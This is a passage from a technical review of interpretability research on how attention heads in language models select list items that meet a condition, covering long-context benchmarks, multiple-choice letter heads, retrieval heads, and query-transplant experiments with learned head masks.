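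The condition in the Dresden example is much like "is in Peru" in the landmark prompts, where Llama-8B, a model of similar size to Qwen2.5-7B, got 98.2% right, so linking a landmark to its location is not the hard part for models of this size. The landmark prompts give the candidates in a short list, whereas in NoLiMa the model must find one relevant sentence among thousands of words. Attention spread too thinly over a long text could be one reason for the drop. Consistent with this, a method that adjusts how attention uses position, depending on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 36.7% to 56.5% with 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% with 32,000.

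### Finding what is missing

A condition can also be about absence, as when a user asks which guests on a list have not replied. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked which ones were missing. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 71.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6. These scores are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

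Finding additions was much easier. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5. They suspect that attention makes missing lines harder to find, because a missing line has no key for a query to match. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But a placeholder also marks the exact spot to look at, which would help any method of comparing the two versions.

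Prompt order affected scores here, unlike on select one. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the two versions of a poem to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.8 to 66.1 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 45.4 to 39.2. With the instructions first, a model can compare the two versions as it reads, though the scores don't show whether this explains the difference.

### Equal scores from different methods

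A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) helps distinguish answers based on the text from answers based on memory. It uses a version of NoLiMa in which the model must also cite the sentences that support its answer. Some of the texts contain a statement that conflicts with general knowledge, so a model that relied on memory could go wrong.

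A correct citation doesn't show how the network selected the sentence. When the question comes before the list, a RASP program that matches the items at the final colon and one that flags them in advance both return "Peach" every time, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them. Llama-70B scores 99.32% on the select one task whether the question comes before or after the list, but experiments on its activations indicate that it relies mainly on a different mechanism in each case.

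## Evidence from where attention heads look

Attention weights are among the easiest parts of a model to inspect. Researchers can measure how much weight each head puts on every earlier token just before the model answers, and check whether most of it falls on the items that meet the condition. They first tried this on multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with the letter of one of a few options.

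### Heads that find the right letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

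To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran 128 questions from six topics that Chinchilla handles well. For each head and MLP, they calculated how much its output directly raised the score of the right letter relative to the average score of all four letters. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a question with a different right answer, the model usually gave the letter of that other answer.

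Some of the 32 heads attended mostly to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output. The researchers call these correct-letter heads. Other heads spread their attention evenly over the letters or always attended to the same one.

Each letter comes before its answer in the prompt, as in "(B) Peach", so the causal mask prevents the activations at "B" from containing anything about the peach. A correct-letter head that attends to "B" therefore can't be comparing answer B with the question. Its query must already indicate which option is right. Other heads, called content gatherers, seem to supply this information by attending from the last token to the text of the right answer, which is closer to what a filter task requires. However, the activations at a later letter can contain information about earlier answers, so some correct-letter heads may also do part of the selecting.

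To find out what the queries contained, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,024 questions and subtracted the averages. Three dimensions accounted for 65% to 80% of the remaining variation, and the heads worked just as well with only these three. Three dimensions are enough for four letters because four points whose average is zero can span at most three dimensions. The keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching cluster.

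The three dimensions seem to combine an item's place in the list with something specific to the letters A to D. If the clusters stood only for "first item in an enumeration", "second item" and so on, the same heads should work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the model's performance, measured by the log-probability of the right letter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the heads put almost no weight on the labels.

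### Heads that answer better than their model

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, examined the line break after each option instead of the letter before it. The line break comes after the whole option, so its activations can contain what the option says. For each head, the researchers multiplied the query at the last token of the prompt by the key at each line break, leaving out the model's usual adjustment for position. They treated the option with the highest product as the head's choice.

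Each model's most accurate head was picked using 5% of the questions and tested on the rest. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, Llama-3-8B gave the right letter 33.5% of the time, while its best head selected the right option 60.9% of the time. This was the largest gain on HellaSwag among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B showed no gain, with 82.5% for the model and 82.1% for its best head. Some smaller models seem to select the right option in their middle layers but then fail to turn it into the right letter.

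Tulchinskii and colleagues call these select-and-copy heads. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they set the output of the ten best heads to zero, and accuracy fell sharply on most of their datasets, sometimes below chance. The models therefore depend on these heads, but it is less clear what the heads match. In these prompts, the question came before the options, so the heads could be reading match flags at the line breaks instead of doing the matching themselves.

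### The layers where the choice appears

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used patching to find where the choice enters the residual stream. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, HellaSwag and a simple task of their own. In that task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. The model needs no outside knowledge and only has to find the letter that goes with "yellow".

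The source and destination prompts contained the same question, with the right answer moved to a different letter. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching a layer before layer 24 didn't change the answer to the colour questions. Patching layer 24 or any later layer made the model give the source prompt's letter. The attention heads in layer 24 produced most of the change, and a single head accounted for their effect. In all three models, the choice entered the last token's residual stream over one to three layers, which were much the same for easy and hard datasets.

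Later layers raised the score of the chosen letter. In Olmo, the attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 increased the chosen letter's lead over the others, while the MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally.

The model may first represent its choice as a position in the list. When the source prompt had the labels A to D, the destination prompt had 1 to 4, and the right answer was in the same position in both, patching pointed to layer 29 instead of layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right answer and layer 29 encodes its label. With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, before switching to the right labels at layer 29. Both results fit the enumeration account of Chinchilla's heads, including the weakness with unfamiliar labels.

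### Measuring attention to matching items

Multiple-choice prompts mix the selection of an item with the search for its label. Sen Sharma and colleagues avoid this by using plain lists, and they measure how well each head's attention picks out the match:

filter score = attention to the matching item − attention to the most attended non-match

The score uses the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, summed over each item's tokens. Each list has exactly one match. In the earlier toy example, the fruit query put 93.2% of the weight on the peach and 1.7% on each other item, for a score of 0.915. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the start token, 8% on the peach and 0.5% on each other item scores only 0.075. A head that always puts all its weight on the last of five items scores 1 when that item matches and −1 when it doesn't. If the match is equally likely to be in any position,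 that head averages −0.6, so a head can't get a high average by always attending to the same position.

In Llama-70B, heads in the middle layers had higher scores than those in the early or late layers. The filter heads that the researchers later identified by experiment are also there, with 37 of the 40 that have the strongest individual effects in layers 28 to 39 out of 80. By then the model has had many layers to work out what the items are.

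The researchers also plotted the combined attention of 79 filter heads on requests outside their six main tasks. The heads attended to the matching items when the condition was negated, in examples that required logical deduction or arithmetic, and when the model had to find the odd one out. In the odd-one-out case, the question names no category, so the model has to work out from the list what the other items have in common. When the prompt asked for false information in passages that mixed true and false sentences, the heads attended to the last token of the false sentences, such as one that credited Carl Sagan with a Pulitzer Prize for "The God Delusion".

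The pattern didn't appear when the condition was about rhyme, the number of letters in a word or alphabetical order. These properties depend on a word's sound or spelling, while the conditions that did produce the pattern depend on its meaning. The model may use other heads for sound and spelling, or it may not use attention to select these items at all. The evidence for both groups consists of individual examples without success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the heads handle a negated condition.

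### Finding relevant passages in long documents

When a model answers a question about a long document, the items are passages, and the condition is that a passage helps answer the question. Earlier research identified "retrieval heads" by how often a head attended most to the exact token that the model was copying into its answer. That method can miss heads that find a relevant passage whose words don't appear in the answer.

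Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by how much attention they directed from the words of the question to the relevant passages. They needed only 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 copying heads. Disabling the 32 question-focused heads, about 3% of the total, made the model fail almost completely at the needle-in-a-haystack test, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less damage. *DySCO* (2026), a study of attention in long texts, describes the question-focused heads as looking up context by meaning.

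These heads can also be used to search for relevant passages. When the researchers ranked LongMemEval passages by the attention each received from 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten contained 91.8% of the relevant ones. A similar method that uses every head found 85.3%, and the best separate search model they tested found 79.2%. Most heads therefore add more noise than information about relevance.

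When Zhang and colleagues gave the smaller Llama-3.2-3B only the ten passages that its own heads ranked highest, its score on LongMemEval rose from 28.1% to 48.6%. Most of this gain probably came from shortening the text, since ten passages chosen by keyword search raised the score to 44.9%.

A head could also get a high score because the relevant documents happened to be where it usually attends. In *Expert Heads* (2026), Wu, Qu and colleagues controlled for this by putting the relevant documents in nine different positions. They used 5,000 questions, each with two relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones. They counted a head as active if it attended more to both relevant documents than to any of the others. An expert head had to be active in over 60% of the samples at every position and rank in the top 10% of active heads by attention to the relevant documents.

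The few heads that passed were in layers 8 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layers 15 to 19 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Those in Qwen-2.5-7B tended to be deeper, in layers 14 to 24 of 28. The heads were active more often when the model answered correctly, but easy questions could cause both the activity and the correct answers.

The researchers then combined the document rankings from five expert heads in Llama-3-8B, based on how strongly each head attended to each document while the model wrote its answer. The table shows the share of the two top-ranked documents that were relevant.

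| Ranking method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five expert heads | 90.7% | 83.6% | 77.3% |
| BGE, the best search model tested | 75.2% | 70.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, asked to rank the documents | 66.3% | 69.6% | 76.5% |

The heads have a clear lead on two of the three datasets. Wu and colleagues had chosen them using HotpotQA questions, but they also lead on MuSiQue, so they work on other questions too. On 2WikiMultiHopQA there is little difference, and with attention from the question instead of the answer, the heads got 73.5%, below BGE. As with select-and-copy heads, a model's attention can contain a better selection than the model gives when asked.

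In both studies the question came after the documents, so the causal mask prevented the model from marking passages as relevant before it read the question. But the heads' queries might still contain the position of a passage that other heads had already found, as the queries of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads seem to.

### Matching the same word

The three GPT-2 heads that detect repeated words also select earlier tokens, but mostly by matching the same word. Balogh tested them with 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence repeated a word such as "doctor", another replaced the repeat with a synonym such as "physician", and the third had no repeat. When a word was repeated, the heads put 45% to 48% of their attention on its first occurrence and less than 1% on a random earlier word.

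A synonym received 1%, 8% or 29% as much attention as a true repeat, depending on the head. A filter head, in contrast, has to match "fruit" with "peach", which are not even synonyms. This difference fits the location of the repetition heads in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers, where the model has had little chance to add meaning to the words.

A fourth head at first seemed to belong with them, but it was attending to the earlier text in general. It put 51 times as much attention on repeated words as on random ones, and it gave more false alarms as the number of different words increased, as one would expect from a detector with limited memory. However, the texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head responded to every new word, even in texts with only five different words, and so did ordinary heads used for comparison.

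### Whether attention explains the answer

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights, even when interpreted correctly, explain what a model does. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten's *Why Attention Is Not Explanation* (2020), which both argue that the weights don't.

A head can attend to the right item without affecting the answer. The value it copies may be close to zero, so it helps to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, as Lieberum and colleagues did. Later layers may not use what the head copies, or other heads may supply the same information. The model may also have already chosen the item, so that the attention pattern results from that choice.

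Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects in the smallest GPT-2. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. Then they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. On their scale, 1 means the model treats the true subject as the subject, and 0 means it treats the wrong noun that way.

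The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, but it should have fallen below 0.5 if the heads determined the subject. To see whether these heads had special influence, the researchers did the same to random sets of four heads, resampling the heads and sentences 100,000 times. When they compared the two possible continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the samples, too many to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. When they compared the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network also carry information about the subject, or that the heads had more influence earlier in training. The study covers one small model and one kind of sentence.

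*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that processes images as well as text. Disabling up to 64 heads, ranked by shifts in their attention, left the model's choice unchanged in at least 87% of cases. By contrast, disabling the select-and-copy heads or the question-focused retrieval heads did severe damage. Researchers therefore have to test each group of heads to learn whether its attention pattern matters to the answer.

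Sen Sharma and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 79 heads in Llama-70B: taking the heads with the highest filter scores, taking the heads with the largest effects when patched one at a time, and training a mask to select heads that together change the answer as intended. They then moved each set's queries from one prompt to another and measured the set's causality score, the share of trials in which the model chose the item that met the condition from the first prompt.

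The heads selected with the learned mask had the highest causality score, ahead of those selected by filter score. This is partly because training the mask rewards almost the same outcome that the causality score measures. Training also selects the heads as a group, whereas the filter score is calculated for each head separately and doesn't measure whether the rest of the model uses that head's output. Attention therefore helps locate the filter heads, but it doesn't identify the most effective set.

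The comparison also gives some support to using attention patterns as evidence. The method for learning the mask doesn't use information about where heads attend, yet the selected heads, as a group, consistently attend to the items that meet the condition.

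## Moving the condition from one prompt to another

If a filter head's query carries the condition, a query from a prompt about fruit should make the model find the fruit in a different list, even when the question after that list asks for a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Two years earlier, in *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) had moved whole questions between prompts in a similar way. They covered a wider range of tasks and models but learned less about the parts of the model involved.

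### An old question about a new story

Each of Variengien and Winsor's prompts combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as "What is the city of the story?". In one example, the source prompt asks for the city, and the destination prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copied the residual stream at a single layer, at the last token, from the source run into the destination run. The model then answered "Paris", which correctly answers the source prompt's question for the destination prompt's story. The researchers call this effect request-patching.

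The effect of patching depends on the layer. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, probably because later layers could still bring in the destination prompt's question. At layers 15 and 16, the patched model answered the source question about the destination story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. After layer 27, it mostly gave the source prompt's answer. The last token therefore seems to receive the question in the middle layers and retrieve the answer some layers later.

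Variengien and Winsor built 15 tasks in six areas: answering questions about stories, translating, recalling facts, tracking which object has which property, continuing a pattern and reading code. Each task has the form of a database query that selects one entry, such as the name whose role is "city", so it resembles a filter task with a single match. They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters.

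The models were accurate enough to study in 106 combinations of model and task. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the expected answer at least 70% of the probability that it normally gives to right answers. This figure comes from the best layer in each combination, so it doesn't show that every middle layer would work. The effect seemed to be missing when large models had to continue an abstract letter pattern.

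Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the moved vector seems to represent the question's meaning rather than its wording or position. Patching can also override misleading text. When Variengien and Winsor inserted passages that led Pythia-12b to name the wrong city, its accuracy fell to 15.5%. Patching in the residual stream from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5%.

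But the residual stream contains all the information gathered at the last token, so this method can't show which part of it carries the question or how the model finds the answer. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that retrieved the answer changed with the content of the story. One head retrieved the city when it was Cusco but contributed little for other cities. Filter heads would have to be more general, since the same small group is supposed to find fruit, vehicles and actors.

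Sen Sharma and colleagues tried a similar whole-layer patch on lists in Llama-70B, with the question at the end of the prompt. Patching a middle layer, between about 30 and 55, made the model choose the item that met the source prompt's condition in about 70% of trials. Patching after layer 60 made it give the source prompt's answer instead. Most of the filter heads are in layers 28 to 39, so they plausibly carry the condition.

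### Three runs of the model

In an example from Sen Sharma and colleagues, the source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. The experiment has three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes the cherry prompt and answers "Cherry". The researchers save a filter head's query at the last token, the colon after "Answer".
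2. In the destination run, the model processes the binder prompt normally and answers "Scooter".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the binder prompt again, but the researchers replace the head's query at the colon with the saved one.

The peach is the target, the item in the destination list that meets the source prompt's condition. The two lists have no items in common, so the model can't output "peach" by copying the source answer. It also can't do so by answering the destination prompt's question.

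The researchers did this with a single head, number 19 in layer 35. It attended to the fruit in the source run and the vehicle in the destination run. After the patch, it attended to the fruit in the destination list, as expected. The patch changed only the head's query at the colon. The keys and values still came from the destination prompt, and the word "vehicle" was still available to every other head.

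The colon is usually at a different place in the two prompts. Llama models represent position by rotating each query and key by an amount that depends on where the token is in the text, so a query copied after rotation could carry the wrong position. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore save the query before this rotation, and the patched run applies the rotation for the destination prompt. They take the success of these transplants as a sign that filter heads respond mainly to meaning and only slightly to position.

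### Finding a group of heads

Moving one head's query usually isn't enough to change the model's answer. In the example, the other filter heads still have vehicle queries and continue to favour the scooter, and backup heads may also counteract the change. Head 19 in layer 35 has the largest effect. Moving its query adds an average of 3.5 to the target's logit, the raw score that the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. No other head reaches 1.4, and most of the 40 strongest have an effect below 0.1.

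Llama-70B has 5,120 heads, far too many for researchers to test every possible group. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead trained a mask, a list of switches with one for each head. For every head, the query in the patched run is

query = mask × source query + (1 − mask) × destination query

A head whose switch is 1 gets its query from the cherry prompt, and a head whose switch is 0 keeps its query from the binder prompt. Training adjusts only the switches and leaves the weights of the model alone. It tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as low as possible:

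loss = −(logit of the target) + (average logit of the other items) + λ × (number of heads switched on)

Suppose that, with 79 heads switched on, the peach has a logit of 12, the scooter has 10, and the binder, the watch and the phone have 4 each. The average of the other four is 5.5. With λ at 0.02, the loss is −12 + 5.5 + 0.02 × 79, or −4.92. Switching on one more head adds a penalty of 0.02, so it lowers the total only if it widens the gap between the peach's logit and the average of the others by more than 0.02.

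The researchers tried values of λ between 0 and 1. When λ was too low, the mask included heads that added noise, and when it was too high, it left out heads that mattered. The best value they found was 0.02, which selected 79 heads, or about 1.5% of the total. They trained this mask on 1,024 examples, all English select-one prompts about types of object, with the items on one line and the question last.

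### Scoring the transplants

The causality score is the share of trials in which the patched model gives the target a higher probability than any other item in the destination list. It is stricter than the loss in that a trial fails if the scooter is still ahead of the peach, even when the other items' logits are low enough to keep the loss low. But it ignores words that aren't in the list, which makes it more lenient in that respect.

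Without an effective patch, the model chooses the scooter, so the 20% accuracy of random guessing among five items isn't the right baseline. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the queries of 79 random heads, the causality score was 0.

They also tried 79 heads from each of three types earlier researchers had described. Function vector heads, which carry a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples, scored 0.002. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, scored 0. Concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word rather than its tokens, scored 0.080, although they raised the target's logit by 5.2 on average. A rise of that size is often not enough to lift the target's logit above that of the item the model would otherwise choose.

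For their main results, the researchers replaced the queries at both the colon and the word "Answer", one token earlier. The model may start to match items at "Answer", and a patch at the colon alone would leave the results of that matching in place. Including "Answer" made little difference. For types of object, the causality score was 0.863 with both tokens and 0.819 with the colon alone.

### Conditions that the mask was not trained on

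The object prompts used for scoring are the same kind as those used to train the mask, so a high score on them is partly expected. The other conditions are a harder test because the researchers kept the same heads and changed only the prompts.

| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
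| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | 0.387* | 0.525* |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 | 0.492* | 0.492* |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 | | |

The asterisks mark prompts that began with an instruction to recall the relevant facts. This instruction raised Llama-70B's scores for nationality and landmarks by about 10 points. The researchers used the same method to find a separate set of heads for each model.

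Most of the scores are each based on 512 trials, so chance can move a score near 0.85 by about 0.03 in either direction and a score near 0.5 by about 0.04. The difference between objects and professions in Llama-70B may therefore be due to chance. Heads selected in training for finding fruit and vehicles were about as good at finding actors.

Nationality and landmarks are harder. Llama-70B answers at least 99% of ordinary prompts about them correctly, so the model has the knowledge, but moving the condition through these 79 heads wasn't enough to make it choose the target in nearly half of the trials. Other heads may carry part of the condition, or the items' keys may not make a person's nationality easy to match. Asking the model to recall the facts first improves the results, which suggests that the keys are at least part of the reason.

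The rhyming condition hardly transfers. This fits the heads' attention patterns, which also failed to pick out rhyming words. The transplant therefore doesn't work for every condition.

### Longer lists, other layouts and other languages

The transplant doesn't depend on short lists, at least within the range Sen Sharma and colleagues tried. With seven items besides the target in the destination list, the causality score for Llama-70B was still close to 0.8. Such lists are much too short to test the limit that softmax puts on attention in very long prompts.

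The researchers also moved the query from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another. An English request for a fruit, for example, should make the model choose the fruit from a Thai list. Llama-70B's scores remained high across languages. In Gemma-27B, scores for the 25 combinations of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai ranged from 0.760 (French to English) to 0.852 (English to Thai). English to English scored 0.824, in the middle of that range, so switching languages lowered scores little or not at all.

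The heads could hardly do this by matching the word "fruit" itself, since the Thai list has no English words. The condition must be in a form that fits the keys of items in any of the five languages. The researchers chose the heads using only English prompts, at least in Llama-70B, so the mask could not have been fitted to the other four languages.

The format of the list also made little difference. In Gemma-27B, moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists gave scores from 0.799 to 0.826 in every combination. The main exception is the order of the question and the list. When the question comes first in both prompts, the score falls to almost zero because the model then relies mainly on another method.

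### From finding the fruit to counting it

The six tasks differ in their final step, so they can be used to test whether the condition is separate from what the model does with the matches. In one test, Sen Sharma and colleagues took the heads that training had selected for one task and used them for transplants within another task. In the other test, they moved the queries themselves between tasks. For example, if a query from "find the fruit" is put into a prompt for counting vehicles, the patched model should count the fruit instead.

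In Llama-70B, the heads were largely interchangeable among the four tasks that name an item: select one, select one by letter, select first and select last. Scores were generally 0.70 or higher. The main exception was the heads selected for the letter task, which did less well on the other tasks. The researchers suggest that choosing a letter may be easier for the model than naming the item, and so need fewer heads. Training selected 45 heads for the letter task and 79 for select one.

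Heads from the select tasks failed on counting, but heads from counting worked to some extent on the select tasks. The researchers infer that counting uses some of the same heads but also needs other parts of the model, which they haven't identified. For checking whether a match exists, training selected only 21 heads, and these had a low causality score even on that task. The model probably answers such questions in another way.

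Moving queries between tasks gave similar results, with slightly lower scores. But queries from select first and select last worked well only within their own task and poorly in the others. A query for "the first building" may therefore combine "building" and "first" in a way that is hard to separate. If it also favours items near the start of a list, for example, it could make the model pick the wrong item when a prompt only asks for a building.

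The same filter heads can apply many conditions to many kinds of list, but mainly when the answer is one of the items or its letter. They were less general in the smaller models, Gemma-9B and Llama-8B, which scored lower than the larger models when the researchers moved heads or queries between tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that a small model has to use each head for several purposes, which would mix the condition with other information.

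### Does the query carry "fruit" or "cherry"?

A high causality score doesn't show what the moved queries contain. In the source run, the model has already found the cherry by the time the later filter heads compute their queries, so those queries might encode the cherry itself instead of the condition "is a fruit". In the destination list, the peach is more like a cherry than the scooter is, so a query that matches items similar to a cherry would also select the peach.

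To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source lists that contain no valid answer. In the example, they would remove the cherry and ask for the fruit among a knife, pants and an ambulance, so the source run has no fruit to pass on. The transplant still succeeded in 410 of 512 trials, a causality score of 0.80, and raised the target's logit by an average of 8.1. With a valid answer in the source list, the score was 0.863 and the average rise was 9.0.

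This control shows that the queries can carry the condition even when there is no matching item. They could still contain something like a typical fruit, which the model derives from the word "fruit" in the question. But a query that selects whatever resembles a typical fruit would pick the same items as a test for fruit, at least among ordinary items. Distinguishing the two would require unusual items, such as a tomato.

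The transplant makes it unlikely that the heads are collecting an item that earlier layers had already selected. The question in the destination prompt asks for a vehicle, which gives earlier layers no basis for selecting the peach. The network must therefore select the peach after the fruit queries enter it, although several filter heads in successive layers may contribute.

### The position of the old answer

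In some failures, the patched model chose the item in the same position as the source answer. The cherry is first in its list, so the corresponding mistake would be to choose the binder. The whole-layer patches had a similar side effect in the middle layers, where they raised the score of the item in the source answer's position, though less than they raised the target's.

This is probably because the heads are spread over many layers. The earlier ones may have found the cherry and written "first item" into the residual stream at the colon. A later head computes its query from that residual stream, so its query can contain both the condition and the position. When the researchers move the query, they move both.

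To remove the position, they made several versions of the source prompt with the cherry in different places and averaged the queries. If the query for version i is roughly

query i = condition + position i

then the average keeps the condition, which is the same every time, and mixes the positions so that none stands out. This raised the causality scores by 7 to 10 points, and the main results include it. The improvement suggests that the two kinds of information are at least partly separate in the query, since otherwise a simple average would not remove one and keep the other.

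### Adding two conditions

In the toy example, a sum of two queries selected the items that met either condition. To test this in a real model, Sen Sharma and colleagues added the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit to those from a prompt that asked for a vehicle, then moved the sum into a prompt with a third condition, such as "is clothing". The list in that third prompt always had exactly one item that met either of the first two conditions. The model chose that item in 334 of 512 trials, a causality score of 0.65, and the item's logit rose by 6.8 on average.

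A sum that kept only one of the two conditions would fail whenever the item met the other one. If the items were evenly divided between the two conditions, it could succeed in at most about half of the trials. The observed 65% is well above that, so the sum usually keeps both conditions to some extent. But 65% is also well below the 86% for a single condition, possibly because the two queries interfere with each other.

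The test gives little evidence of how the model would handle a list with both a peach and a scooter, because no list had more than one match. It also doesn't distinguish "fruit or vehicle" from a looser rule that favours the item with the most in common with the two source conditions.

### Can training the mask create a false result?

The researchers trained the mask to make the transplant succeed, so success on similar prompts doesn't by itself show that the model normally works this way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an optimised patch can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

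Their argument concerns patches that replace only part of an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first differs between the source and destination prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 in both prompts. The source activation is (1, 0) and the destination activation is (−1, 0).

Now suppose that training chooses to patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which lies between the two entries. The patch measures how far each activation extends along v and adds the difference to the destination:

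patched = destination + (source · v − destination · v) v

The source has a component of 0.71 along v, and the destination has −0.71. The difference is 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 times v, which is (1, 1), to the destination's (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The second entry was 0 in both prompts but is now 1. This switches on a dormant route and changes the model's answer, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that v carries the information the model uses.

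Makelov and colleagues found this in practice. In a task where a small model has to work out which of two people receives something, they used training to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method. In the same task, they also found a direction that the model does use, and they confirmed it with further experiments on how parts of the network interact. They advise looking for evidence beyond the change in the final answer.

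Transplanting filter heads avoids the simplest form of this problem, because it replaces a head's whole query with one from another prompt and so can't mix two entries along a diagonal as in the example. But the choice of heads to patch is still learned. Suppose moving the fruit query in one head raises the peach's logit by 2, and moving it in another lowers it by 2. Moving both leaves the logit unchanged, but a mask that patches only the first head makes the peach more likely. The patched network would then be in a state that no normal prompt produces.

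*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. Researchers often test whether a network follows a proposed procedure by translating its activations into the steps of that procedure, changing a step and checking whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any procedure. On the same task of working out who receives something, translations reached 100% accuracy even with language models whose weights were still random, so the success came entirely from the translation and not from anything the models had learned.

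The mask for the filter heads is far less flexible, since it has only one switch per head and can't transform the queries. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise in this general form when the translation is restricted, for example to linear functions. Their use of random networks still suggests a useful check, which is to train a mask on a Llama model with random weights. A causality score near zero would show that the mask can't produce the effect without a trained mechanism.

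Transfer to new kinds of prompt is good evidence that the mask hasn't merely adapted to its training examples. The 79 heads have a causality score of 0.836 for professions, even though the mask was trained only on objects. The transplants also work between languages and between list formats. The scores for nationality and landmarks are lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and give weaker support.

Transfer can't fully rule out a dormant route, because heads that can apply any condition about meaning might still do little in normal use. The selected heads also attend to the matching items in ordinary prompts, with no patch, although training didn't reward this. This is some evidence against a dormant route, but disabling the heads tests more directly whether the model needs them.

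### The range of prompts and models

All of the scores come from prompts built on a few fixed templates. The source and destination prompts always end with the same two tokens, because the researchers need matching tokens to replace the queries at both positions. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that consistent templates may have led the model to use particular methods. A request in the middle of a conversation, or one that describes the condition over several sentences, might spread the condition over more tokens than the patch covers.

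Scoring only the first token also leaves out requests for a full list of matches, where the model would have to reapply the condition for each item or remember which ones it has already named. And the trials include only prompts the model answers correctly without a patch, so the scores don't show what the queries contain when the model makes a mistake.

The four models belong to two families, Llama and Gemma, and all date from 2024. Similar heads appear in both families, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, so they are less likely to be a peculiarity of one training run. But Sen Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks with the same design can learn different methods for the same operation when trained on different data, so models from other families may filter lists without such heads.

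## What the queries and keys contain

If a filter head's query carries the condition, its keys should carry what each item is. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by adding a step to the query transplant. In the earlier example, the destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. After transplanting the fruit query, the researchers would also swap the peach's and the watch's keys in each filter head, leaving the values in place.

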